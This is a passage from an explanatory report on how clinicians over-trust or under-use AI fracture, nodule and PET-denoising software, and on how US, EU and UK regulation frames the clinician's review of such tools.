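Out of 1,000 fractures, the clinician gains 42 and loses 18, and so finds 924 instead of 900. Changing one figure at a time gives:

| Change | Gained | Lost | Found, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | 18 | 924 |
| Software flags 30% of the clinician's misses | 21 | 18 | 903 |
| Clinician accepts 40% of the correct marks | 24 | 18 | 906 |
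| Clinician drops 5% of their own findings | 42 | 45 | 897 |
| Clinician finds only 70% alone | 126 | 14 | 812 |

The software flags only 60% of the fractures that clinicians miss, well below the sensitivities that makers publish, because these fractures tend to be hard for the network to detect too. The bottom row shows why non-specialists have the most to gain.

A small change in the share of dropped findings matters a lot because it applies to all 900 fractures that the clinician would have found without the software. Two per cent of 900 is 18 fractures. The clinician only has a reason to drop a finding where the software marks nothing, so if the software marks 810 of the 900, the clinician drops 18 of the remaining 90, or one in five.

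Clinicians raise some false alarms by accepting the software's false marks, and avoid others by dropping a mistaken suspicion when the software marks nothing.

*Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department* measured how first-year residents changed their diagnoses when they used the software. They corrected a wrong diagnosis in 4.1% of patients and abandoned a right one in 1.5%, so about one in four of these changes was for the worse. The software still helped overall, raising sensitivity from 83.7% to 87.3% and specificity from 90.7% to 92.4%.

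### Accepting a false mark

The best-known experiment on automation bias used mammograms (breast X-rays). In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious the breast looks. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting a category for each mammogram, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first 10 were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

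| Readers' experience | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggested category was too high, the nearest equivalent of a false mark, inexperienced readers followed it more than very experienced readers did.

The radiologists never read the mammograms without suggestions, so the drop from about 80% to 20% combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones. Nobody can tell how the inexperienced readers would have done alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, also cautions against applying the figures directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated.

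*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a later experiment, had nine readers look for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, on 20 MRI scans of the brain's arteries, with and without the software's marks. On scans where the software had made false marks, inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the marks, but in only 7 of 30 with them. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. The exact figures mean little with so few readers, but the marks misled inexperienced readers most, as one would expect.

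In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) deliberately used a poor fracture-detection network, which was right on only 12 of 21 arm and hand examinations. Forty radiographers and 54 students each assessed three of the examinations. Their accuracy fell when the network was wrong, especially among the students. Trust in the network also declined during the study, so participants had noticed a problem, but this didn't fully protect them from its errors.

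### Trusting a missing mark

An X-ray that the software leaves unmarked looks the same whether the bone is intact or the software has missed a break. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested how a tool's misses affect specialists. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without software. Six weeks later they read them again with a commercial tool made by Lunit. The researchers had chosen the cases so that the tool would miss 14 of the 40 cancers. On those 14, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it.

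In the invented fracture figures, the software misses 130 of the 1,000 fractures, and the clinician alone finds 90 of those, or 69%. If the clinician found only 39% of the 130 when reading with the software, they would miss 39 fractures they would have found alone, instead of 18. The total found would fall from 924 to 903, and almost all of the software's benefit would be lost.

Ten people reading mammograms is a small sample for this conclusion, and the researchers call their work a pilot study. The readers always worked without the software first, so the order may have contributed to the fall. But they were experienced specialists, so inexperience can't explain it.

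Eye tracking showed that when the tool missed a cancer, readers' gaze settled on the image 0.44 times a second, compared with 0.47 without the tool. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane attributes the drop in sensitivity to readers searching less. He may be partly right, but a 6% reduction in looking seems too small to explain why sensitivity fell by nearly half. It seems more likely that readers often looked at the cancer but dismissed it because the tool hadn't marked it. If so, telling them to search harder won't solve the problem.

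False marks did no harm in this experiment. On 14 normal mammograms that the tool had wrongly marked, readers' specificity rose from 21% without the tool to 39% with it. The scores shown with the marks may have helped. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which the tool made three marks, with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers saw something suspicious on it without the tool, but only two did with the tool, perhaps because the low scores reassured them.

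Taib and colleagues suggest that software makers should focus on missing fewer cancers, because readers can dismiss false marks. This makes sense for screening specialists. But the main users of fracture software in urgent care are more like the inexperienced readers in the aneurysm study, who did not dismiss false marks, so a lower threshold for marking fractures could do more harm there.

The closest evidence for chest CT comes from software that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) studied radiologists who used it in ordinary practice. They accepted negative results more readily than positive ones, but follow-up imaging was more likely to support them when they overruled a negative result and diagnosed a clot than when they rejected a positive result.

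### Rejecting a correct mark

Clinicians also ignore software when it is right. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, calls this algorithmic aversion.

Clinicians have good reason to be wary of the software. In *Navigating the Spectrum*, chest X-ray software alone produced 1.7 times as many positive findings as radiologists using it. Someone who rejects that many marks will sometimes reject a correct one. A senior radiologist quoted in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* also said that many colleagues had bad experiences with older detection software.

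*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), a working paper that first appeared in 2023, measured underuse most precisely. In the study, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays drawn from 324 Stanford patients and estimated how likely various abnormalities were. Sometimes they also saw an AI model's probabilities, and sometimes the patient's clinical history. The study treated the average opinion of five chest specialists as the correct answer.

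The model was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. Seeing the patient's clinical history, which the model did not receive, reduced their error by 4%.

To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reader who combines both sources of evidence correctly. In their model,

new odds = (strength of the AI evidence)^b × (own odds)^d

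where b and d are both 1 for the ideal reader. For the radiologists, the estimates were b = 0.26 and d = 0.88. Suppose that a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4. The AI model then gives a result that is 16 times as likely in a patient with the disease as in one without it. If this is independent evidence, the ideal reader moves to odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. The radiologist, with the estimated weights, only gets to 38%.

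The model's output harmed some readings because radiologists treated it as fresh evidence, although it came from the X-ray they had just read themselves. When the model gave a probability between 20% and 60%, they raised their own estimates on average, whereas an ideal reader who had seen the same image would have lowered them. Predictions in this range therefore did harm, while those close to zero helped, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Giving the output too little weight would, on its own, have wasted some of the model's value without making anyone worse, since a reader who adjusts an estimate too little in the right direction still improves it.

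*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) found the same neglect of AI advice in its own experiment. People also gave the advice more weight when they believed the AI was accurate. That may help reconcile these results with Dratsch's, whose readers had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row. The form of the advice may matter too, because it's easier to adopt a ready-made category than to decide how to use a probability.

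Using fracture software in ordinary practice has been similarly disappointing. *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* compared two periods at a hospital in Budapest. Radiologists reported X-rays without BoneView in November 2023 and could choose to consult it in February 2024. They found 89.0% of fractures in the first period and 90.0% in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. BoneView alone found 93.5% of the fractures in February.

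The radiologists missed 57 fractures that February, and the study's counts imply that BoneView had flagged all 57. It is suspicious that the radiologists and BoneView never missed the same fracture, and the single expert who set the correct answers may have overlooked some. Using the software was optional, so nobody may have opened its marks for some of the 57. BoneView's sensitivity was also higher in February than in November, when it was 87.8%, probably because the February fractures were easier to detect. If so, the radiologists' result is slightly worse than it looks.

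Telling clinicians to follow the software would be a mistake, though. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* tested software on patients with osteogenesis imperfecta, a condition that makes bones break easily. On 86 occasions, at least five radiologists contradicted the software, and they were right on 76 of them. Mostly, they had seen a fracture that the software missed. A nurse alone in urgent care at night can't check whether five radiologists would agree with her, so it's much harder for her to know when to overrule the software.

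### Stopping the search too early

Finding one abnormality can make a reader stop looking for others, which radiologists call satisfaction of search. Software could make this worse by marking a finding as soon as the image opens.

The Budapest figures give a rough idea of how often radiologists miss a fracture in a patient after finding another. In February, with BoneView available, they missed 57 fractures in total, but missed every fracture in only about 20 patients. So at most 37 of the missed fractures were in patients in whom they had found another. In November, without the software, it was at most 39. Access to the software's marks doesn't seem to have made this problem much worse, but it did not solve it.

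Eye tracking shows that the software's marks redirect radiologists' attention. Jessie Gommers of Radboud University and her colleagues had 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. According to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, the radiologists spent more time on the areas the software flagged and less on the rest of the breast. Their overall accuracy improved, but the Radiological Society of North America's *AI spots more lesions on mammograms* (2025) reports no clear change in sensitivity, specificity or reading time. For breast cancer, the narrower focus seems to have done no harm.

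Detection software might do more harm when the important finding is something it was not built to mark. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (2026) describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules. The researchers had inserted a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan, and about 83% of the radiologists missed it. They were not using detection software, so a narrow task was enough to make them miss it. The article suggests that AI could help by highlighting every anomaly. But a tool that marks only nodules would not mark the gorilla, and it might focus the reader even more on nodules.

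### Who gains from the software

Less experienced readers appeared to gain most in several of the fracture and nodule studies. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, looked for this pattern in data on 140 radiologists from Agarwal's experiment, covering 15 findings on chest X-rays, but did not find it. Neither years of experience, specialising in chest imaging nor having used AI before predicted who would benefit. Radiologists who did poorly without the software did not reliably gain more from it either.

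Yu and colleagues also explain how a study can produce that last pattern by accident. Suppose two equally good radiologists read the same 30 X-rays, and one has bad luck with a few difficult ones. When they read the X-rays again with software, the unlucky one will probably do better because the bad luck doesn't repeat, so the software seems to have helped the weaker reader. To avoid this, Yu and colleagues measured skill on one set of cases and the benefit from software on another. When they used the same cases for both, a strong but false relationship appeared.

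There is good reason to distrust claims that software helps the weakest readers most if a study identifies those readers by their unaided scores on the same cases, because luck affects those scores. The objection is weaker for studies that group readers by seniority, which luck doesn't affect. The radiologists in Yu's study also saw only probabilities. A box around a subtle fracture may help a junior doctor in a way that a percentage can't, because it shows where to look.

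The size of the model's error mattered more than who was reading. On a scale of 0 to 100, radiologists' estimates improved by an average of 0.7 points when the model was off by less than 20, and got worse by 16.8 points when it was off by more than 80. The model was off by more than 80 in only 371 readings, compared with about 176,000 where it was off by less than 20.

Senior doctors can also gain a lot outside their speciality. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, emergency medicine specialists improved by 42.6 points on chest X-rays with subtle signs of pneumothorax, which is air trapped around the lung. A hospital can't tell from job titles alone who needs the software or who will use it well. Yu and colleagues recommend testing each radiologist with the software on realistic cases.

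### Do the proposed remedies work?

The most common advice is to form an opinion before looking at the software's output, which Pesapane calls the cheapest protection available. This is sensible, but it doesn't fully prevent errors. Rainey's participants gave their own answer before they saw the network's, and wrong output still lowered their accuracy. The residents in the children's emergency department also made an initial diagnosis, and sometimes abandoned a correct one after seeing the software's output.

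Reading first doesn't prevent underuse either. Some of the radiologists behind Agarwal's estimates read 50 patients without the AI model and then again with it, and underuse was still the dominant pattern. Committing to an answer may even make people more reluctant to change it. In the one study that compared both arrangements with the same readers, sensitivity for nodules was almost the same. The stronger argument for reading first is that it leaves an independent opinion that a hospital can later compare with the software's output.

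RSNA's *AI bias may impair accuracy* reports that Dratsch proposed displaying the probability behind each output. The radiologists in Agarwal's study saw such probabilities and performed worse when they were middling. Participants in Rainey's study also saw a percentage. Part of the difficulty is that a score often isn't a probability. Pesapane points out that an output of 87 does not mean an 87% chance of cancer.

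Agarwal's results suggest hiding the output when it is uncertain. That could work for a tool that gives percentages, but fracture software would need a separate label for uncertain cases. Without one, a clinician would take the missing output for a negative result, which may be the more dangerous mistake.

A heatmap is meant to explain a network's output by colouring the parts of the image that most influenced it. Rainey's participants saw heatmaps as well as diagnoses, but wrong output still misled them. Pesapane warns that a heatmap shows where the network found something but not why, and that it can make a wrong answer more convincing. Yu and colleagues think explanations or fuller reports might help radiologists get something useful even from inaccurate predictions, but their experiment included neither.

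Agarwal's radiologists received written instructions, a video, figures on the model's accuracy and 50 example X-rays with its output, and they had to pass a comprehension test. Despite this fairly thorough training, they combined the evidence badly. About 60% had used AI tools before, but such experience made no clear difference in Yu's analysis.

*Educational insights of artificial intelligence assisted chest radiograph interpretation* (2025) argues for showing staff real examples of the software's successes and mistakes. This is sensible, particularly if the examples come from the product staff use, but a collection of examples doesn't show whether people read images better after studying it.

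Dratsch also suggested making users feel accountable for their decisions. Agarwal and colleagues offered some radiologists a chance of a $120 bonus for accuracy, but it made no significant difference. This suggests that lack of effort wasn't the main problem, though it doesn't refute Dratsch's idea, because a small bonus is a poor substitute for responsibility towards a real patient.

Giving clinicians feedback on how often they and the software are right looks like the most promising approach, although the evidence is indirect. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by Martin in which radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more from AI. People also rely more on AI they believe is accurate, so correcting mistaken beliefs about its accuracy should bring their reliance closer to the right level.

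Pesapane recommends that clinicians write one line whenever they overrule the software or it changes their mind. They can learn from this log only if someone later finds out whether the clinician's initial reading or the software's output was correct, which may take a week for a wrist and a year for a lung nodule. The log also omits fractures that both the clinician and the software missed, because there was no disagreement to record.

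### Time pressure and loss of skill

Experiments have found mixed effects on reading time. In Taib's study, the median reading time was 25 seconds for mammograms without marks and 34 seconds for those with four or more. Agarwal's radiologists were about 4% slower with AI. In *Deep Learning for Chest X-ray Diagnosis*, 111 radiologists took 3,279 seconds to read 50 X-rays unaided and 1,926 seconds, or 41% less time, to read 50 others with software. However, they all read without software first, so some of the difference probably came from practice.

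Hurried clinicians may check the software's output less carefully. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, the meta-analysis on nodules by Singh and colleagues, notes that fatigue and time constraints make nodules harder to detect even without software. The protocol for the SAMURAI trial, *Systematic assessment of the medical utility of radiology and diagnostic Artificial Intelligence*, describes non-specialists reading X-rays in busy and distracting emergency departments. Agarwal's radiologists, by contrast, worked remotely and had no set time limit. To test whether time pressure makes clinicians less careful, an experiment would have to give the same readers the same cases with more and less time, and none of the experiments above did.

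Loss of skill is harder to study because it would develop over months or years. A radiologist who always works with the software's marks on the screen may become worse at searching without them, and a trainee may never learn to search properly. AuntMinnie reports that Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna, in an editorial on Taib's study, asks for particular care with residents for this reason.

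The experiments give only a little evidence on whether using AI worsens radiologists' later unaided readings. Agarwal and colleagues varied the order in which radiologists worked with and without AI, and found no sign that the order affected the quality of their diagnoses. So a session with AI did not noticeably worsen the unaided readings that followed, but this does not rule out a decline over a career of using it.

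*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* covers a longer period. Disagreements between radiologists and the embolism software fell sharply after its introduction and then levelled off. The radiologists may have learned when to trust the software, or they may have stopped questioning it, but the study can't show which. Regularly testing them without the software would help to find out, because radiologists who had only learned when to trust it should score as well as they did before it was introduced.

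Higher agreement between readers can likewise be good or bad. In the study of children with osteogenesis imperfecta, agreement rose from 0.52 to 0.74 with software, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Patients benefit if their diagnosis depends less on who is on duty. But if readers all follow the same software, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and a colleague's second opinion becomes less useful.

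### Why these remedies mostly fail for denoised PET images

A PET denoiser produces no marks for the physician to accept or reject. The calculation at the start of this section compares what a clinician finds alone with what changes when the marks appear. It does not apply to a physician who sees only the denoised image, because that physician has no earlier reading to change or defend.

If physicians read a PET scan before seeing the denoised version, they would have to start with the grainy original, which may not be clear enough for a firm opinion. If their reading then disagreed with the denoised image, they would have to decide whether the software had removed noise or a lesion.

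A single confidence score for the whole image doesn't help much either, because a denoised image can be reliable in the liver and wrong at one small spot in the lung. Physicians' own doubt is also a poor guide, since readers in Lausanne remained about as certain when the denoised images came from far too few counts. Explaining how the network processed the pixels would not recover the missing counts.

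Clinicians also rarely find out when the software was wrong. A patient with a missed wrist fracture tends to come back in pain, but if a denoiser erases a small lesion and a later scan shows it, the physician will probably assume that the cancer has grown.

Training can help if it teaches physicians when to distrust a clean-looking PET image after noise removal, so that they can request a longer scan before the patient leaves the department.

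## What regulators allow the tools to do

Companies that sell fracture and nodule software tell regulators, in each product's intended use, that a clinician will make the decision. This makes the product easier to sell legally. The US FDA's product database, *TPLC*, lists software that points out possible nodules on CT in a middle risk class and software that diagnoses them in the highest.

### How an intended use describes the clinician

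TechCare Trauma, a fracture detection tool from the French company Milvue, is typical. The company's 2025 documents, published by the FDA, describe the tool's results as "not intended to be used on a stand-alone basis for clinical decision-making". The user makes the main diagnostic and treatment decisions. Any clinician with the authority to diagnose fractures can use the tool, whether they work in family practice, urgent care or radiology.

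Fujifilm's Synapse Lung Nodule AI has a narrower role. FDA (2026) cleared it for sale on 27 May as a concurrent reader "to aid the radiologist in the detection of pulmonary nodules", but only on scans from lung cancer screening. The radiologist must also have the original CT and may not rely on the software to tell benign nodules from malignant ones.

Products that look interchangeable can differ in these details. AVIEW Lung Nodule CAD is a second reader rather than a concurrent one. Innolitics also records a recommendation to use one version only with a particular series of Siemens scanners. According to Innolitics' *Rayvolve*, that tool's American clearance of May 2026 names radiologists and emergency physicians as its users. This leaves out nurses, who may be the first to look at an X-ray in urgent care. The clearance also covers only patients aged two and over, although NICE lists Rayvolve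 for patients of any age.

SubtleHD-PET's official indications are one sentence about reducing noise in PET images made with any tracer, and they do not mention a clinician. According to Innolitics, the 2021 version of SubtlePET was for "use by radiologists and nuclear medicine physicians". A comparison table in the newer product's paperwork still lists them as intended users. The omission probably makes no practical difference, since a physician reads the scan anyway.

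More importantly, Fujifilm's indications rule out reading its software's output without the original CT, but SubtleHD-PET's indications don't mention reading the original images at all. SubtleHD-PET does keep those images, but only its technical description says so. A department that sends only the denoised images to the reading screen is therefore not clearly violating the intended use.

### Clearance by comparison

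American law sorts medical devices into three classes by the controls they need. Class I devices need only general rules, class II devices also need "special controls" such as performance standards, and class III devices normally need full premarket approval (FDA, 2025). Tools that mark fractures, mark lung nodules or remove noise from PET images are all class II.

Most class II devices reach the market through a premarket notification, known as a 510(k). The maker picks a similar device already legally on sale, called the predicate, and shows that the new device has the same intended use. The maker must also show that any technical differences don't raise new kinds of safety question or make the new device less safe or effective. If the FDA agrees, it finds the two "substantially equivalent" and the maker can start selling. In the second quarter of 2026, the FDA authorised 84 of 86 AI devices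 through this route, according to Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026). The other two used De Novo, the route for devices with no predicate.

Devices that regulators consider equivalent can differ quite a lot. Milvue compared TechCare Trauma with BoneView, but TechCare Trauma also covers babies and fluid in the elbow, and leaves out the spine. Fujifilm's software draws boxes on the original scan, whereas its predicate, ClearRead CT, makes a second copy with the blood vessels suppressed.

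Subtle Medical used Claritas iPET and an earlier SubtlePET as predicates for SubtleHD-PET. According to the FDA summary, Claritas iPET uses a modified version of an older kind of filter, while SubtleHD-PET uses a pair of neural networks. The FDA accepted the comparison because all three products remove noise from PET images.

The weakness of clearance by comparison is that equivalence to an older device means little if the evidence for that device was thin. Subtle Medical submitted only bench tests for SubtlePET in 2018 and again in 2021. The FDA did have a reader study when it cleared SubtleHD-PET, but the requirement to match a predicate doesn't guarantee that the evidence will improve.

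### What each class requires

The table compares four of the FDA's class II categories for imaging software. The numbers refer to sections of Title 21 of the federal regulations, and most of the details come from eCFR, the government's online edition.

| Category | Examples | The clinician's part | What the maker must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 892.2090, detection and diagnosis | Fractures on X-rays | A complete review, using the patient's history as well | Users detect or diagnose better with the software |
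| 892.2070, image analysers | Nodules on chest X-rays, tooth decay | A full review; the software may not triage or recommend a diagnosis | Users perform better with the software |
| 892.2080, triage | Scans that may be urgent | Reading every scan, as without the software | Triage works, for example by shortening the wait for urgent scans |
| 892.2050, image processing | PET denoising, nodules on CT | Interpreting the images | No performance test in the regulation itself |

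The image analyser category mentions nodules only on X-rays, and the FDA's database lists CT nodule detection under image processing, together with PET denoising. According to Innolitics' *21 CFR 892.2050*, the special controls for image processing are voluntary standards for storing, compressing and displaying images, which don't require the software to detect nodules accurately.

The FDA's guidance on detection software, *Computer-Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device Data*, covers CT nodule products by name. According to *From X-Rays to AI*, a guide to radiology regulation, regulators often want a study in which every reader interprets every case both with and without the software. FDA guidance is not legally binding, but a company that ignores it can expect its application to stall.

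Fujifilm ran such a study, in which fifteen chest radiologists read 300 screening scans twice, at least four weeks apart. Their accuracy rose from 0.77 to 0.84 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and they saved about 46 seconds per scan. The clearance, however, covers radiologists in general, not only chest specialists. The regulation for fracture software requires test readers to match the intended users in training, certification and experience, but the image processing category has no such rule.

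Even under the stricter rule, the maker has to show that readers do better overall with the software, but it doesn't have to count the correct findings they abandon because the software marked nothing. In the earlier invented example, a clinician using the software found 42 fractures they would otherwise have missed, but dropped 18 they had correctly identified. A maker could present that as an improvement without reporting the 18 separately, and a hospital wouldn't know how often its doctors abandon a correct diagnosis because of the tool.

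Under the triage rules, the software may notify a clinician about a scan but may not mark a location on it or take any scan out of the queue.

For denoising, the tests are mainly about image quality. For SubtleHD-PET, Subtle Medical had to meet targets for noise, image quality and added or missing lesions, but it only had to report how much SUVs changed, with no limit on the size of the change.

### After the sale

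The FDA regulates companies far more than it regulates clinicians. It could act against Milvue if the company advertised TechCare Trauma as a replacement for a doctor. But American law bars the FDA from interfering with how practitioners use a legally marketed device on their own patients. A radiologist who turns on AVIEW's marks before searching the scan ignores the product's instructions, but the FDA would not normally know or intervene.

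Makers can build some limits into the product, because software can check which body part an image shows. TechCare Trauma labels an examination "not processed" if every image is outside its scope, and adds an asterisk to its result if only some are. This is a good way to stop people from taking the absence of a box on a skull X-ray to mean that there is no fracture. It is much harder to enforce a proper reading by a doctor, because software can't easily check how carefully the doctor has looked at the image.

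American hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, but they can do so only if someone suspects the device. When a doctor and the software both miss a fracture, the record shows only the doctor's error.

### Agreeing on changes in advance

A maker normally needs a new 510(k) for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for developers of neural networks, who often want to retrain them on new data. A predetermined change control plan lets the maker agree on changes with the FDA in advance. The plan describes each change, how the maker will test it and what effect it could have. Once the FDA has cleared the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without another 510(k).

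SubtleHD-PET has such a plan, which allows Subtle Medical to add strength settings for the denoising. The company may also add training and test data from patients of other ages, other body regions, and new scanners, detectors and tracers. It must issue release notes and updated instructions with every version. If it departs from the plan in a way that significantly affects safety, federal law requires it to apply again.

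New training data should make the software work for more patients, so it makes sense to let a company add them without months of paperwork. The extra strength settings are more worrying. Subtle Medical wants them so that each user can get the look they prefer, but appearance is a poor guide to accuracy. Physicians who rated GE's PET software gave the highest marks for image quality to the setting that distorted SUVmax most. The public summary of SubtleHD-PET's plan gives no limit on how much a new setting may change SUVs.

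Physicians also need to know when the software has changed, particularly if they are comparing scans from before and after an update. Subtle Medical's customer staff deliver the new instructions to the hospital, and somebody there has to pass them on.

In June 2026 the FDA created a separate category, 892.2055, for machine-learning software that takes measurements from images and has a change control plan. Makers in that category must give users a version history, current performance figures and an explanation of how the maker will tell them about changes. These rules would be useful for denoisers too, but they don't apply to SubtleHD-PET, which is in the older image processing category. Change control plans are still fairly uncommon. Innolitics found references to them in the records of 12 of the 86 devices from the second quarter.

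### The petition to skip the review

On 22 October 2025, Harrison.ai, which makes radiology software, asked the FDA to drop the 510(k) requirement for many new detection, diagnosis and triage products. A company would qualify if it already had a clearance for a similar type of device and promised to monitor its products, be open about them and train users. The existing special controls would still apply, but the FDA would no longer check the evidence before a product went on sale.

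"Similar" was a loose term. For a detection or diagnosis tool, a clearance in any of three categories would have been enough, so a company with cleared software for tooth decay could have launched a fracture detector without review. (The petition left out the image processing category, so CT nodule tools and PET denoisers would have needed clearance anyway.)

In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, Harrison.ai cites a projected shortage of up to 42,000 radiologists in the United States by 2033. It estimates that AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks there, far less than in Europe or the Asia-Pacific region, and blames regulation for the difference.

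Most of the 45 or so public comments opposed the petition. RSNA, the radiologists' society, objected that the exemption would cover entirely new products as well as small changes to old ones. The American College of Radiology set out conditions in case the FDA went ahead. AuntMinnie's *ACR sends FDA a wish list for AI device 510(k) exemption petition* lists several, including fewer eligible companies, properly qualified users and more direct FDA oversight of exempt devices.

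The FDA refused the petition for an exemption on 1 April 2026. The law treats such a petition as granted if the agency doesn't respond within 180 days, which would have been around 20 April. Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *This Week at FDA* that the agency considered the exemption against the public interest and beyond its legal powers.

The FDA's most telling reason for rejecting the exemption was its experience with past applications. Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, reports that the agency looked at every device it had cleared under one detection or diagnosis product code over several years. It had put each of those applications on hold at some point, partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many came from companies that already had a clearance for such software. This is strong evidence against trusting a company to test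 its next product properly just because it has passed once.

Harrison.ai had also argued that radiologists would readily notice if a change made the software less safe, because they see the images themselves. The FDA answered that a patient's correct diagnosis may not be known until after the software has misled someone. The mammogram experiment by Taib and colleagues supports the FDA here, because its specialists could also see the images.

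Radiologists are in short supply, but the 510(k) process probably doesn't explain why American hospitals use so little AI. Carey counts at least 255 radiology AI devices that the FDA cleared in 2025, though this doesn't show how many products companies abandoned or never submitted. The FDA suggested that makers use change control plans to get some of the flexibility they want. These plans help a company update a cleared product, but not launch a new one faster.

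### The European Union

A company that sells this software in the EU needs a CE mark under the Medical Device Regulation. The regulation bases a product's intended use, which it calls "intended purpose", on the maker's label, instructions and advertising. A company therefore can't say in the instructions that a clinician will review the results and then advertise the product as a way to avoid that review.

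The device classes, from lowest to highest, are I, IIa, IIb and III. Software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It moves up to IIb if the resulting decision could cause serious deterioration or lead to surgery, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A missed lung cancer can be fatal, but EU guidance also considers how much the software contributes to the decision, so software that only informs a clinician can stay in a lower class. Here too, makers have a good commercial reason to keep the clinician in the intended use.

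An independent organisation called a notified body checks the maker's evidence for software in class IIa or higher. Software that needs this check also counts as "high-risk" under the EU's AI Act, which adds duties for makers and hospitals.

Article 14 of the Act, on human oversight, requires the maker to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and ignore or override that output. The maker must also help users stay aware of automation bias. Awareness is a fairly weak protection, since the participants in Rainey's study grew wary of the network and it still misled them.

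Overriding a denoised PET image would mean going back to the original, so the natural way for a maker to comply would be to always let users open the original with one click.

Article 26 applies to the organisation that uses the system, here the hospital. The hospital must follow the maker's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, tell the maker about risks, stop using the system if necessary, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. In American device law, the reading order in the instructions mainly binds the maker, but under Article 26 a European hospital would itself be at fault if it used a second-reader tool as a concurrent reader.

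"Authority" matters in that list because a newly qualified nurse may be formally allowed to overrule the software but feel unable to do so at three in the morning. A hospital that takes the article seriously would have to address this.

The AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply to these tools yet. The EU's Omnibus, a law that amends the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved those duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported that month. The 2027 date applies to uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring. Medical devices come under the 2028 date because they are high-risk through EU product safety law. The Act's own list also includes triage of emergency patients, so a tool sold for that purpose might have to comply in 2027. Until the duties apply, hospitals and makers have only the Medical Device Regulation and national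 law to follow.

Software already on the market by the deadline will largely be exempt from the new duties unless its maker changes the design significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by a later deadline. The duties may also change again, because in December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the AI Act where Articles 14 and 26 would not apply directly. If the EU's lawmakers adopt the proposal, any similar requirements would have to come through the device rules.

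### The United Kingdom

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) doesn't assess most devices itself, though people often speak of "MHRA approval". A company gets a UKCA mark, usually after a check by an approved body, or relies on its European CE mark, which Britain still accepts. The company then registers the product with the MHRA, which can investigate problems and restrict sales. British device law still follows older EU directives, under which makers could certify some diagnostic software themselves. Since June 2025, makers have had stricter duties to monitor devices in use and must report most serious incidents within 15 days.

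The more important protection for the final read comes from radiation law. The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017, known as IR(ME)R, apply to X-rays, CT and PET in Great Britain, and Northern Ireland has its own version. The employer, usually an NHS trust, must ensure that somebody records a clinical evaluation of every patient's exposure, because a hospital shouldn't irradiate a patient and then fail to use the result.

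This duty applies whatever software the hospital has bought and whatever intended use the maker has written for it. The trust can't satisfy the duty by showing a device certificate. In England, the Care Quality Commission inspects hospitals for compliance.

A trust can entitle someone other than a radiologist to evaluate the image, such as a reporting radiographer or an orthopaedic surgeon who writes a note in the patient's record. The regulations set no fixed deadline, so a report can comply even if it arrives two weeks after a patient went home with an untreated wrist fracture.

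On the most natural reading of the regulations, software can't count as the evaluator. The regulations give the task to an "operator", a person whom the employer has entitled to carry it out. The operator must have adequate training, and the employer must keep a record of it. An employer can't entitle or train a computer program in this sense. A hospital that filed the software's "no fracture" result as the only evaluation would very probably be breaking the law.

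The regulations are less clear about how much the human has to do. They don't specify how long the operator must look, or whether the operator should form an opinion before seeing the software's result. A radiographer who opens each X-ray, glances at it and accepts the software's answer has probably recorded a valid evaluation. Signing off 200 negative results in a batch without opening the images probably doesn't count, because evaluating an exposure means interpreting it, though a hospital could argue that the wording allows it.

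## How hospitals organise checking and monitoring

The law can require that a competent person evaluates every image, but the hospital decides who looks at what, in which order, and what happens when that person and the software disagree. A lot depends on whether anybody looks again later, and the three tools differ in this:

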